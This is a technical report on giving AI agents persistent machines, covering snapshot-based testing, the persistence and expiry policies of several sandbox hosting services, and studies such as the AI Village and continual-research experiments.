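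A model can also choose different actions from the same starting point. Zhou and colleagues ran the model Kimi-K2.6 four times on each of 30 competition mathematics problems, using a harness called OpenCode. The model solved every problem at least once but failed 16 of the 120 attempts. Memory is cleared between attempts by default, so the failures probably reflect the model's randomness rather than data left over from earlier attempts. Measuring this variation requires repeated trials.

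### Testing an agent on a machine with a history

Resetting the machine before every task makes scores fair, but it also means the tests don't reproduce the conditions of a persistent computer. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey based on 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that single-task tests miss a whole class of failures. For example, an old note may override newer evidence, or a malicious instruction saved in one session may take effect much later. A test that wipes the machine ends too early to detect either. Ding and colleagues propose a pilot protocol that gives an agent a stream of events, takes snapshots of its state, and scores whether that state changed correctly and can be repaired.

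A benchmark that resets its machines can still record what the agent would have left behind. For some tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* checks whether background programs are still running and whether disk use is excessive. In one audio-mixing task, an agent noticed that about 398 MB of disk space remained, downloaded 372 MB of files anyway, and filled the disk. The machine was restored before the next task, but on a persistent computer that task would have started with a full disk.

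Another approach is to fill the machine with a user's records before the test begins. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 iPhone apps built around one fictional person, Jordan Avery, whose records are consistent from app to app. For example, a takeaway order in one app appears as a charge in the banking app and a receipt in the mail app. Of the 133 tasks, 27 use a single app and 60 combine several. The other 46 depend on patterns that aren't written down anywhere, as when the agent has to find Jordan's most common route and book a ride along it.

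The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 52% of all tasks and 54% of those that depended on Jordan's habits. It had a text listing of the buttons and labels on the screen, which an ordinary phone agent would lack. With screenshots alone, it passed only 9% of the habit tasks. Much of the difficulty was therefore in operating the phone rather than in understanding the history. *iPrefBench* (2026) extends the same simulator by arranging Jordan's records as a dated timeline and letting the agent question a simulated user.

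Both benchmarks use a history that researchers wrote in advance. Every task in iOSWorld begins from the same prepared state, so an agent never has to deal with mistakes it made in earlier tasks. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* comes closer to testing this by carrying an agent's saved notes into a second conversation.

Zhou and colleagues ran mathematics problems in sequence, resetting the task files between attempts but letting the agent's memory build up. They also collected memory on one year's competition problems and froze it for use on the next year's. Compared with clearing the memory each time, both methods helped one harness and hurt the other two. Because the frozen memory had the same effect, the gains and losses can't have come only from the order of the test problems. The harnesses stored and retrieved memories differently, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of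 memory works best.

### Running trials from copies of an aged machine

As with the frozen memory, a tester could save an aged computer once and start every trial from a separate copy, which would make the test fair without erasing the machine's past. Jang and colleagues already test on clones of a prepared phone simulator, running eight at a time on a computer with 36 GB of memory. The procedure might go as follows for an accounts assistant that has used one machine for six months.

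1. Take a snapshot between tasks, including memory if any running programs matter. Record the date and the versions of the model and harness.
2. Start one copy with no network connection. Replace its real logins with test accounts, point it at stand-ins for the bank, mailbox and bookkeeping service, and save the result as the test snapshot. Otherwise a scheduled job could contact the real bank from every copy.
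3. Set the clock to the date of the original snapshot, and keep it there for each trial.
4. Make a new copy for every trial, reset the stand-in services, run one task and save the results. Then delete the copy, even if the trial crashed.
5. Run the same tasks equally often on fresh machines, with the same model, documents and stand-in services.

Suppose the agent passes 78 of 100 trials on the aged copies and 88 of 100 on fresh machines. With so few trials, the margin of error on that ten-point gap is also about ten points either way, so the gap could be due to chance. Running 400 trials on each would halve that margin.

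If the gap persists, the tester can look for its cause by changing one layer at a time. The tester might delete only the agent's notes from one set of copies and restore only the original settings file on another. If deleting the notes brings the score back to the fresh machine's level, the notes are the likely cause.

All copies of a snapshot share one machine's history. Running a thousand trials on them would measure that machine very precisely but show little about whether other machines age in the same way. Finding that out requires snapshots from several machines. Monthly snapshots of one machine would show whether its age is affecting the results, provided they are all tested with the same model so that the effect of a model upgrade isn't mistaken for the effect of age.

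Copies can also be used to test a sequence of tasks. The tester starts one copy, lets the agent do six months' accounts in a row without a reset, and scores the series as a single trial. Leftovers from one month can then affect the next, as they would in real use. The tester repeats the series on further copies, some with the independent tasks in a different order, so every series begins from the same machine state.

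## Keeping one machine for weeks or months

An operator can copy an aged machine only if some service has kept it, and hosting companies have made keeping one much easier since the start of 2026. Fly.io's post *Code And Let Live*, published that January, argues for lasting machines and calls ephemeral sandboxes "obsolete". It also introduced the company's own alternative, Sprites, which are Linux VMs that start in a second or two and keep their disks until the user deletes them.

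### Fly.io's case against disposable sandboxes

Programmers keep the same development environment from one piece of work to the next, and Fly.io sees no reason for agents to do otherwise. On a lasting machine, an agent begins each new change with the same libraries installed.

A saved copy of a prepared machine achieves much of this. In April 2026 Cloudflare reported that starting a sandbox, copying the JavaScript project axios and installing its libraries took 30 seconds, while restoring a backup took two. For the Elixir project with the 13-minute setup, a 12-hour cache still requires at least one full setup every working day. A lasting machine needs only one in total, plus updates, but it does its tasks one at a time. Running 20 at once takes 20 machines, and the quickest way to prepare them is to copy a snapshot, a technique Fly.io considers unnecessary.

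But such caches save only the setup. The advantage of a lasting machine is that it also keeps half-finished edits and tools that the agent installed on Tuesday and needs again on Thursday.

Fly.io also objects to time limits because they can cut off long jobs, such as one in which an agent wrote a documentation site by building and testing code examples one at a time. But if nearly all runs are as short as Fly.io guesses, the limits affect few of them. An external session log also lets a new container take over between the short steps of a long job, though it can't help when a single program has to run for ten hours without stopping.

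The post's third complaint is about the outside storage that people build to keep data after the wipe, which is a lot of work for a small job. Even agents do this, passing information forward in "plan files" that look like prose but often serve as crude databases. But outside storage also protects data when a server fails, and Sprites depend on it too. According to *The Design & Implementation of Sprites*, the lasting copy of each disk is in object storage, a network service for storing large amounts of data, and the server's own drive is only a cache. Fly.io has put the outside storage underneath the file system, so neither the developer nor the agent has to set it up.

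An agent that keeps its machine after writing the code can also see how the code behaves. Fly.io's Phoenix.new runs an agent on the same machine as the application the agent wrote. When a visitor triggers an error, the agent sees it in the application's log and starts to investigate. Fly.io concedes that a developer could send the logs to an agent elsewhere, so sharing a machine is convenient but not necessary.

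Fly.io's writers differ on how far to take the idea. *Code And Let Live* predicts that people will increasingly run personal applications on the machines where agents built them, although it advises against serving millions of users from a Sprite. The design post's author is "not so sure". He would build and test an application on a Sprite, then package it as a container for wider use. The argument for a lasting machine is strongest when one user's work continues over days and is slow to set up, and weak when a team sends off many short, unrelated tasks at once.

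### Saving the disk and rolling it back

Sprites keep old versions of a disk through copy-on-write, meaning the system writes a change to a new place instead of overwriting the old data. In the design Fly.io described in January 2026, the disk consists of chunks that never change once written and a map of which chunks make up each file.

Suppose the accounts assistant's spreadsheet occupies chunks 1, 2 and 3. The assistant makes a checkpoint, Fly.io's word for a disk snapshot, and the system saves a copy of the map. When the assistant edits the middle of the spreadsheet, the system writes the change to a new chunk, 4, and the current map becomes 1, 4, 3. The checkpoint's map still lists 1, 2, 3. To roll back, the system makes the old map current again.

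Neither operation copies the spreadsheet, so both are fast. Willison (2026), in *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*, says a checkpoint takes around 300 milliseconds. He discloses that Fly.io sponsors some of his work. A restore took about one second in Fly.io's demonstration. The company has since described a newer storage system that doesn't use the separate map but still relies on copy-on-write.

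A checkpoint saves the files, installed packages and databases on the disk, but not memory. According to *Checkpoints*, restoring one restarts the environment and ends every open session. An agent can make a checkpoint before a risky upgrade and restore it if the upgrade fails. But if the harness runs on the Sprite itself, the restore also stops the agent, and the task won't continue unless something restarts the harness.

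Often the agent doesn't need a full rollback. The last five checkpoints appear on the Sprite as read-only folders, so the accounts assistant could compare the current settings file with last week's and copy back only the older version of that file. A full restore would discard every good change made since. Fly.io also makes checkpoints automatically, but it deletes older ones over time, so a user who may want to return to June's machine in December has to make their own checkpoint in June and keep it.

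### Saving memory as well

Preserving running programs takes more work. The service stops the VM, saves its memory to storage, and later loads it back so that each program continues where it left off. E2B, which rents sandboxes for agents, does this by default when a user pauses one. Pausing takes about four seconds per gigabyte of memory, and resuming takes about one second.

For a machine with 16 GB of memory, the pause takes

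16 × 4 = 64 seconds.

The user may not notice, because the pause comes after the work and resuming is quick. But an agent that pauses after each of 20 short exchanges in a day would spend about 21 minutes saving memory. With 2 GB of memory, it would spend less than three minutes. A pause is also of little use when the next message is likely to arrive within a minute.

E2B can save the disk alone, which is faster, but the sandbox then has to reboot. According to E2B, a reboot takes several seconds, and somebody has to restart any service that was running. E2B can also make a disk-only save without the user choosing it. If an automatic pause is due while the server is still finishing an earlier snapshot of the same sandbox, E2B keeps trying for up to about two minutes, then saves only the disk. The company says this never happens under normal conditions, but work held only in memory isn't completely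 safe.

Sprites go through two stages of sleep. After about 30 seconds without activity, the VM suspends with its memory intact, and it can resume in 100 to 500 milliseconds. If it stays idle long enough, Fly.io stops it completely and drops the memory. Waking then takes one to two seconds, and programs start from scratch. *Lifecycle and Persistence* gives no time for the change between stages, and users can't see when it happens.

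Fly.io promises more than this elsewhere. *Everyone says computers now*, its later comparison of services, says "Sleep keeps your memory" and describes leaving a computer and returning the next Thursday to find the editor open and the server still running. On a Sprite that has dropped its memory, the files would still be there, but the editor would be closed, and the server would be running only if the user had registered it for automatic restart.

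### Waking up and restarting programs

Each Sprite has a web address that works while the machine is asleep. Suppose the accounts assistant runs a small program that accepts late invoices, and a supplier's system sends one to that address mid-month. Fly.io's proxy receives the request, wakes the VM, starts the invoice program if it isn't running, and passes the request on. The only difference for the supplier's system is a slower reply than usual.

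A VM that wakes only when it receives a request can't wake itself. If the assistant has scheduled a download for two in the morning and the VM is asleep by then, the program that should start the download isn't running. A scheduler outside the machine has to send a request at the right time.

A machine can also go to sleep too early. On a Sprite, a background program that isn't handling requests doesn't count as activity, so an agent running in the background could be paused in the middle of its work. To prevent this, the agent can create what Fly.io calls a "task", a temporary hold that keeps the machine awake until it expires.

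After a full stop, the machine's programs have to be started again. Fly.io calls a program that the machine restarts automatically a service. Its *Services* explains that the user can set the order in which services start, for instance a database before the application that reads from it. The machine also restarts a service that crashes, and it treats a kill as a crash. An agent that doesn't know this may kill a faulty service and find it running again a moment later. To keep the service stopped, the agent has to use the stop command.

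Vercel, another hosting company, starts a new VM from the saved disk each time a sandbox resumes and leaves any restarting to the developer, according to Vercel's *Persistence*. The developer can use one hook to install libraries when the sandbox is first created and another to restart background programs each time it resumes.

### What breaks when a machine resumes

Network connections rarely survive a pause. Sprites drop them in both stages of sleep, E2B disconnects outside clients, and Modal's *Snapshots* says that Modal, another sandbox host, closes them when it saves memory. A web page can load again, but a half-finished upload may have to start over. A program that keeps a database connection open will get an error the next time it uses that connection, and it will recover only if its author wrote code to reconnect.

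A less obvious failure occurs when an access token expires while the machine sleeps. Suppose a program fetches a token when it starts, and the machine then sleeps for four weeks with its memory intact. When the machine wakes, the program still holds the old token, which the remote service now rejects. The program will recover if it requests a new token after a rejection, but if it requests one only at startup, it will keep failing because waking the machine doesn't restart the program.

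The clock can also cause problems for programs. A suspended VM may resume with the time at which it was suspended, then jump forward when it syncs its clock with another computer. Before the jump, the accounts assistant could put March's date on April's entries. The jump itself can make a download with a ten-minute limit time out, because a month appears to have passed. Programs that count only the time they have been running may instead wait out the rest of the ten minutes for a reply that will never come.

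A clean reboot avoids many of these faults because every program goes through its normal startup. It can also bring in updates. A sandbox that E2B pauses and resumes with its memory keeps the same version of E2B's control program. To get a newer version, the user can pause the sandbox with only its disk saved and let it reboot. Losing the memory may therefore be an advantage for a machine that is paused for weeks, provided that the agent has saved its work.

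### When two machines wake from one snapshot

Another problem is that copies of a memory snapshot share some data that should be unique to each machine, because each copy starts with everything the original had in memory. E2B lets users start many sandboxes from one such snapshot, which is useful for trying several approaches from the same point.

Random numbers are the clearest case. Many programs produce them with a formula that turns one stored number, the state, into the next. A toy version is

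next = (5 × current + 3) mod 16,

where "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16. If the state is 7 when the operator takes the snapshot, the next three numbers are 6, 1 and 8. Every copy will produce 6, 1 and 8. Real generators use far larger numbers, but copying their state has the same effect.

Suppose two copies of the accounts assistant each post a different invoice and label it with a "random" reference. The references match, so the bookkeeping service may mistake the second invoice for a duplicate of the first and discard it. The consequences are worse if the random numbers serve as encryption keys, because anyone who controls one copy may be able to work out another copy's keys.

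The remedy is to give each copy fresh randomness and new identifiers before it does any work, which Brooker and colleagues call restoring uniqueness in a 2021 paper on microVM snapshots. Saving only the disk avoids copying memory, but identifiers and keys stored in files will still be the same on every copy. Resuming a paused machine once does not duplicate random numbers, but restoring the same memory snapshot twice does, even if the first copy has been deleted, because the second will repeat the numbers the first generated.

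Restoring a machine from a snapshot can break outside systems' references to it. When Modal restores a memory snapshot, it creates a new sandbox, which has a new identifier according to Fly.io's comparison. A web address or queued job that uses the old identifier no longer reaches the machine.

### What six services keep, and for how long

The table lists what each service keeps when a machine stops, according to its own documentation. AgentCore is the agent hosting service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

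| | What survives | How long | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sprites** | Disk, and memory for a while | Until the user deletes it | 0.1–0.5 s with memory, 1–2 s without |
| **E2B, paused** | Disk and memory | Until the user deletes it | About 1 s |
| **Modal, disk snapshot** | Disk | 30 days from creation by default | None stated |
| **Modal, memory snapshot** | Disk and memory | 7 days from creation | None stated |
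| **Vercel** | Disk | 30 days from last use by default | None stated |
| **AWS AgentCore, session storage** | One folder, up to 1 GB | 14 days without use | None stated |
| **Cloudflare Sandbox** | Nothing, unless the developer makes a backup | Not applicable | 2 s from a backup, in one example |

Fly.io's comparison is less reliable than these documents. Fly.io says Vercel keeps programs running, but Vercel saves only the disk and gives developers a hook for restarting programs. Fly.io also found no documentation of a lasting web address at E2B, but E2B can wake a paused sandbox when somebody requests one of the sandbox's addresses.

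The figures for E2B apply only to paused sandboxes. By default, E2B destroys a new sandbox after five minutes, so a developer who forgets to change one setting loses everything in it. Vercel and Modal use longer timers, which can be harder to notice.

Suppose the accounts assistant runs for an hour on the first of each month. Its 1 February snapshot is still there on 1 March. Under either company's default settings, its 1 March snapshot expires on 31 March, a day before the next run. Seven of the year's twelve gaps between runs last 31 days, so the assistant would lose its machine in each of them, even though a trial in February had gone well. Both companies let users turn the expiry off.

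A program can ask Vercel for a sandbox by name and have Vercel create one if none exists. If the sandbox has expired and the program also asks Vercel to resume it at once, Vercel deletes it and creates a new one with the same name. Without that request to resume, the first command fails with an error. The error is the better outcome, because an agent on the new machine might do April's accounts without its notes and never report that anything was missing.

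Modal's memory snapshots have a stricter limit. They expire after a week, and a new snapshot of a restored machine keeps the old expiry date. If a user restores a snapshot after four days and saves the machine again, the new one lasts only three more days. A user who needs longer has to save the disk and restart the programs.

Among the services that keep anything under the default configuration of their storage feature, AWS keeps the least. AWS's *Persist session state across stop/resume with a filesystem configuration (Preview)* describes one folder that survives while the rest of the machine starts clean. A text-recognition program would still be there only if it was installed in that folder instead of the usual system folders. The folder's 1 GB limit, given in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026), leaves little room for large programs. AWS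 also resets the folder when the developer releases a new version of the agent, so releasing a small bug fix can erase the work of every open session.

Cloudflare's Sandbox stops a container after ten minutes without activity, and the next request to the same sandbox name gets a new container with none of the old files, according to Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle*. Developers can prevent this by keeping the container running. In April 2026 Cloudflare promised automatic disk snapshots "in the coming weeks", but in late August it was still telling developers that a stopped container loses all its state.

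These terms can change within months. In March 2026, E2B's *Sandbox persistence* listed a 30-day limit on paused sandboxes, which the company has since removed. In June, Modal kept disk snapshots until the user deleted them, but it now deletes them after 30 days unless the user chooses otherwise. A developer who had set the expiry explicitly would not have been caught out by Modal's change.

### Larger companies and lasting workspaces

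In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Ona, a company that runs development environments in the cloud. OpenAI says Codex's most valuable work now takes hours or days, and that it wants agents to keep working after the user closes their laptop. Ona's environments can run inside a customer's own cloud account, which would let the customer control what the agent can reach and keep the records of what it did.

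The purchase needed regulators' approval, and the companies were to remain separate until it closed. OpenAI's announcement describes what Ona "will" add to Codex, without a release date or a figure for how long an environment would last, so it is evidence of plans rather than of a working product. Codex containers were still cached for at most 12 hours, according to OpenAI's documentation from the same month.

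AWS extended the life of the machine itself. *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the new instances, introduced in August, support sessions of up to 14 days. Several agents can share one machine. The eight-hour limit that Fly.io's comparison lists for AgentCore applies to its older microVMs, where AWS lets a session continue on a new machine after the old one reaches its limit. Microsoft's Azure Foundry gives each session its own VM and restores the agent's home folder when the session resumes, according to InfoQ (2026).

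Cloudflare's newer design, also from August, keeps the files and treats the machine as temporary. Carey and Carroll, in *Your agent needs a computer, not a container*, argue that the world doesn't have enough computing capacity to give every agent a container. Cloudflare has long sold a lighter alternative, the isolate, which runs JavaScript in a walled-off space and starts very quickly. Cloudflare Computer, an early preview, lets an agent use both isolates and containers.

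Cloudflare stores the agent's files in a database, as a virtual file system. The model chooses where to run each command. It could rename the accounts assistant's downloaded statements in an isolate, where a program translates the usual Linux commands into JavaScript. It would need a container to run a text-recognition program on a scanned invoice. The container has access to the same files, and the system copies its changes back to the database. The extracted text remains after the container stops, but the text-recognition program may be lost if the agent installed it outside the shared files.

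Cloudflare's goal is for agents to need a container for less than 10% of their work. Carey and Carroll report that leading models are very good at choosing when to use one, but they give no figures. If the models do choose well, the agent gets most of the continuity of a lasting computer without anyone having to keep one. Running programs don't survive, though, so a job that depends on a database server or an open desktop application would still need a machine that stays on or saves its memory.

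Microsoft takes a different approach because many desktop applications offer no way for other software to control them directly, so an agent has to use the screen as a person would. Its Windows 365 for Agents gives an agent a Windows PC in Microsoft's cloud. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*, a company manages these PCs with the same tools it uses for employees' machines. Each agent has its own identity, and the company can give it narrower permissions than a person would have.

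TechRadar doesn't report whether Microsoft resets these PCs between tasks. An agent with "its own PC" could keep one identity for a year and still receive a clean machine every morning. To check, a buyer can have the agent save a file, install a small program and leave a document open, then end the task and look for all three when the next one starts. The test is worth repeating after a month, because a machine that isn't reset overnight may still be reset after a longer set period.

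## What agents gain from a machine they keep

A machine that passes this test is worth keeping only if later tasks use what is on it. By keeping its machine, the accounts assistant could skip its setup, pick up half-finished work, reuse scripts and skills it has written, consult its notes on the owner and the job, and leave programs running between conversations. A few saved files can provide most of these gains on a new machine.

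| Gain | What has to survive | Does it need the same machine? |
|---|---|---|
| **No repeated setup** | Installed software | No. A copy of the disk made after setup is enough |
| **Half-finished work** | Working files, and sometimes open programs | Not for files saved elsewhere. Unsaved work in an open program needs the machine or a snapshot of its memory |
| **Scripts and skills** | A few text files | No, if the new machine has the tools they call |
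| **Notes on the user and the job** | A few text files | No, if the harness loads them at the start of each task |
| **Programs that run between conversations** | A running program, or a schedule that starts one | Only if the program can't stop. Otherwise an outside scheduler can start a fresh machine |

A skill can move to a new machine in a second, so it is easy to separate from the workspace, although Zhang and colleagues treat the two as a pair.

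### The AI Village

The AI Village appears to be the longest-running public experiment with agents on their own computers. Its agents pursue open-ended goals and talk in a shared chat. AI Digest, a project of the British non-profit Sage, launched it at the start of April 2025. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* lists the first four models as GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

As Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*, each agent has its own Google and GitHub accounts and its own Linux computer, on which it can install any application. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so after every 40 actions the software prompts the agent to write down what to remember. The software adds this entry to the agent's memory and starts a new session with the updated memory in the prompt. When the memory grows too long, the agent condenses it. The memory carries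 over from one goal to the next.

This memory doesn't depend on the agent's computer. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, an export of the project's database, contains about 165,000 memory entries and records of about 37,000 computer-use sessions. An agent whose disk failed could therefore still read what it had been doing. Binksmith says that the memory lasts indefinitely but doesn't say the same about the disks.

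The Village has grown in agents and hours. The 2025 figures below come from the project's newsletter, AI Village, and AI Digest's timeline. Binksmith gives the first figures for 2026. The last row comes from *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* by Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer.

| Date | Agents | Hours each weekday |
|---|---|---|
| **April 2025** | 4 | 2 |
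| **From 18 July 2025** | 7 | 3 |
| **From 22 October 2025** | 10, and 11 by the end of the year | 4 |
| **2026, after the first anniversary** | More than 15 | 4 |
| **Later in 2026** | 27 | 8 |

Binksmith put the cost at around $10,000 a month when the Village had just over 15 agents. Together they worked about 1,300 hours a month, so an hour of one agent's time cost roughly $8. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives about $50,000 a year, which may reflect an earlier and smaller Village.

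Some of the agents' projects could hardly have worked without continuity. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they raised $1,984 over 38 days of short sessions, with help from people in the chat. Much of the effort went into a Twitter campaign, which would have been pointless if the agents had lost their account every night. In July 2025, after a contest to sell merchandise, the agents discovered that each of their T-shirts was on sale in only one size. They still had their shop accounts, so they could spend two days trying to fix the listings.

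In both cases, though, what the agents needed was on Twitter's servers or the T-shirt printer's. The agents also keep all their coding projects on GitHub. Binksmith notes that an agent may come across forgotten information again in those projects or hear about it from another agent. It can also ask a search tool a question, which a second model answers after reading the full transcript of the period.

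Keeping files and accounts often didn't help, because the agents failed to find or use them. According to the timeline, whose summaries a language model wrote, o3 spent a week in August 2025 scrolling through its browser history looking for a spreadsheet. Binksmith describes an agent that drops its Twitter account from its memory and never tweets again, although the account still exists. Having its own computer also doesn't help an agent get files stored elsewhere. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro took two and a half days to receive one file, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025).

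The written records have a similar weakness. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* reports that the agents extended a shared log of the Village's history from 276 entries to 487 over two days in February 2026. But Kozobarich observed that the agents seldom return to what they write. They write guides for newcomers but don't point newcomers to them, and they record lessons they later have to relearn. She compares this with TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world, where written records stabilised what the group knew only when later agents read and reworked them.

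A long history also mattered less than a better model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been in the Village since the first day, while Claude Opus 4.5 arrived near the end of 2025. Opus 4.5 still completed 15 matches in a chess contest to the older model's eight, and built 18 exhibits for an online museum to the older model's eight. The history may still have helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since nobody knows how it would have done without it.

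The Village isn't a controlled experiment, as its newsletter acknowledges, so it can't settle that question. Each model has one continuous copy with one memory, and no second copy starts fresh every morning for comparison. The models, the instructions and the memory system have also changed over time. Even a second copy with a wiped disk would still have the memory text and the online accounts, so the Village shows little about what the computers themselves contribute.

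### The same agents with and without their past

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of five agents working through the same series of tasks with and without their history. There were nine series of related machine-learning tasks, such as forecasting traffic or predicting one column of a table from the others. For each task, the agent usually had 30 minutes to write code, run experiments and pick a final solution. In the persistent runs, it resumed the same conversation and workspace each time, while in the reset runs it began every task with a new conversation and a clean workspace.

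The main measure rewards an agent for finding good solutions early. It is the average, over the whole time allowed, of the best score the agent has reached so far:

U = (1/B) × ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

where B is the time allowed and best(t) is the highest score up to time t, or zero before the first valid solution. Suppose two agents both score 80 out of 100 and never improve on it, but one gets there after 3 minutes and the other after 12. The faster agent's average is 80 × 27/30 = 72, and the slower one's is 80 × 18/30 = 48. They differ by 24 points even though their final results are identical.

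All five agents did better on this measure when they kept their past. Kimi K3 gained the most, at 21.3 points, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 20.9, Claude Opus 5 at 7.5, GPT-5.6-Sol at 6.1 and GPT-5.4 at 3.0. Kimi K3 also reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner. At a score of 70, that head start would by itself add about 21 points, so it could account for nearly all of Kimi K3's gain.

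The persistent agents' average lead shrank from 24.0 points a quarter of the way through to 1.2 points at the deadline, when only two of the five were still ahead. They thus reached a good answer sooner but seldom a better one. For the accounts assistant, that might mean finishing the books in 40 minutes instead of an hour, with about as many errors.

The three smaller gains are uncertain. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol, its gain on this measure varied by up to 7.14 points, more than the gain itself. They ran the other agents only once under each condition. They chose series of related tasks, and on the artificial datasets the advantage generally grew as a series went on. An agent given unrelated jobs would have less to carry over.

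The persistent agents kept both their conversation and their files, so this comparison can't show which of the two helped. In a further experiment, Qin and colleagues varied only the written insights that agents received from earlier work. Some agents got insights relevant to the task, some got shuffled ones, and some got none. Relevant insights didn't consistently improve the final result, but they changed the agents' first solutions and how they searched, so text alone can produce some of the effects of past experience.

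Even within a single long job, an agent can lose track of its work although the computer keeps everything. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 data-analysis jobs averaging 33 requests each. The agents worked in a notebook, a program that keeps variables and results from one request to the next. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly. Accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a job and the last.

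Agents fail later requests partly because these depend on more of the earlier work and so are harder. But Xu and colleagues attribute 52% to 69% of the failures to errors in long-term tracking, in which an early mistake spreads or the agent uses the wrong version of a result. For example, a request might change a cut-off for one question only, and the agent then has to return to the old value. The notebook can hold both versions, but the agent still has to use the right one.

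### Saving the procedure instead of the computer

Skills are easier to study separately from the machine, because researchers can save them and reset everything else. *SKILL.nb* (2026) tests a system that stores an agent's workflows and improves them as it reuses them. The agents did five rounds of tasks on the self-hosted websites of WebArena-Verified. Before each task, the researchers reset the environment and the agent's temporary context, so only the saved workflows and memory carried over. They also shuffled the tasks, changed the starting pages and reworded the requests, which made it harder to succeed by replaying the same steps.

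The success rate still rose over the rounds. A change to a workflow must pass a check before the system adopts it. On 258 of the harder tasks, a variant that accepted changes too readily succeeded only 27.1% of the time and had a regression rate of 22.0%. A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work.

Reusing a procedure can also save money without making the agent more successful. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) compares agents that may use a saved procedure once with agents that may use it repeatedly. Both groups attempted the same 32 small browser tasks, such as logging in or ticking boxes, and solved the same 15. With repeated use, the average input to the model fell from 2,860 to 2,200 tokens per task (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes) and the output fell from 480 to 390, a total reduction of 22%. The agents reused procedures only seven times,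 so reuse might save more on a job that recurs every day.

For the accounts assistant, the equivalent is a skill for matching payments to invoices, with a few test cases that a new version must pass. The skill and its tests could be kept in a repository, and each month's machine could fetch them in seconds.

### What accumulates on an always-on agent

Hermes Agent, open-source software from Nous Research, can run permanently on a small rented server and talk to its user through about 30 services, including Telegram and email. OVHcloud's *My colleague Hermes* describes three weeks of using it to monitor software builds.

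Most of what builds up on the server is text. After a fairly complex task, Hermes writes the procedure into a skill file and refines the file with each use. It also stores its past conversations and can search them. Its scheduler accepts ordinary language, so the author asked once for a summary of the night's failures and now receives one at eight every morning. He no longer has to tell the agent where the logs are, because it has recorded their location in a two-line skill.

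The server costs less than £5 a month, not counting the model. OVHcloud rents out such servers, and one user's three weeks are thin evidence of how well the arrangement works. But the post does show the agent sending a message about a failed build at 10:47 one evening, which it couldn't have done from a closed laptop. A machine had to be running at that moment, but it didn't have to be the same one as the day before. The build system could have started a new one, loaded the notes and sent the same message.

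*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) covers a longer period. Alzahrani, a physician and researcher, used OpenClaw, another open-source agent, on a rented server for 115 days. By the end, the system had accumulated 502 files related to memory, 57 skill files, folders for 17 specialised agents and 4,309 session files. The agent's own records listed 482 completed pieces of work, from manuscripts to software changes, and 889 failures, checks, corrections and changes to its rules.

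Alzahrani traced about $1,961 of spending, or around $4 per completed piece, though he hadn't reconciled all the invoices. The logs contain 8,059 messages from the user, about 84 per active day, and he found no sign that the agent needed less human input as its files accumulated. Instead, the agent took on more kinds of work. Alzahrani was the user, designer and analyst, and he had no period without the agent for comparison.

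He also reports that 83% of the tokens recorded in May were cache reads, meaning text that the model's provider had already processed and could reuse. He takes this as a sign that the work relied on accumulated context. But cache reads also build up within one long conversation, because the agent resends the earlier steps with each new one. So we can't tell from this figure how much the agent used files it had saved weeks before.

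An agent that works between conversations has to act at the right times. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of arranging this. It replayed weeks of real news, market prices and social-media posts on a simulated clock, and tested eight models on eight tasks. In the first arrangement, the agent chose how long to sleep before it continued. In the second, it wrote a small program that watched for events and woke the model. In the third, it kept a list of scheduled jobs, each of which started a short run and then ended.

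Schedules worked better than sleeping on two routine tasks that involved operating a website, where sleeping agents sometimes skipped entire days. Schedules did worse on a forecasting task. Agents with a schedule woke most often, and each time they tended to push their forecasts closer to a definite yes or no, which left many of them confident and wrong. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model with the same arrangement, so one good month of unattended work is weak evidence that the next will be good. Running an agent for weeks can also be expensive, as some of the cheaper models used up $20 in a single run.

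Of the three arrangements, the watching program most needs a machine that stays on. A scheduled job, such as the accounts assistant's monthly run, ends when its work is done, so it can run on a new machine each time if the schedule and notes are stored elsewhere.

### How far a few saved files can go

Much of this evidence supports an alternative to the lasting computer. The harness could start a fresh machine for each task and connect it to a repository, a notes file and a searchable session log, all stored elsewhere. On 1 April the accounts assistant would start on a machine whose image already includes the text-recognition program. It would fetch its matching script and March's half-finished spreadsheet from the repository, and read in its notes that one supplier bills in euros. If a question came up about a February entry, it could search the log, so the owner might never notice that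 the computer was new.

The Village already works partly this way, with its projects on GitHub, its memories in a database and a search tool for its transcripts. Alzahrani's 57 skill files would also be easy to move to another server. This approach helps whoever maintains the agent too, because a person can read a notes file and a repository from beginning to end, but can hardly do that with a disk that has been in use for six months.

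Its main weakness is that somebody has to decide in advance what to save. Suppose the assistant sharpens a blurred scan in March to read an invoice number, and leaves the sharper version in a temporary folder. In June the supplier disputes the invoice. A kept disk may still have the file, while a fresh machine has only the original scan and a log entry showing that the assistant sharpened it. Saved files are also a poor substitute for a running program, or for a database that takes longer to copy than the task takes to finish.

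A kept disk preserves things that nobody thought to save, but the agent still has to find them. The week o3 spent looking for a spreadsheet suggests that agents can't be relied on to do that, at least with 2025 models.

None of these studies measures how much the machine adds beyond the notes, because none keeps the notes in both conditions and wipes the machine between tasks in only one. The table shows which combinations the experiments cover.

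| | Notes or conversation kept | Notes and conversation wiped |
|---|---|---|
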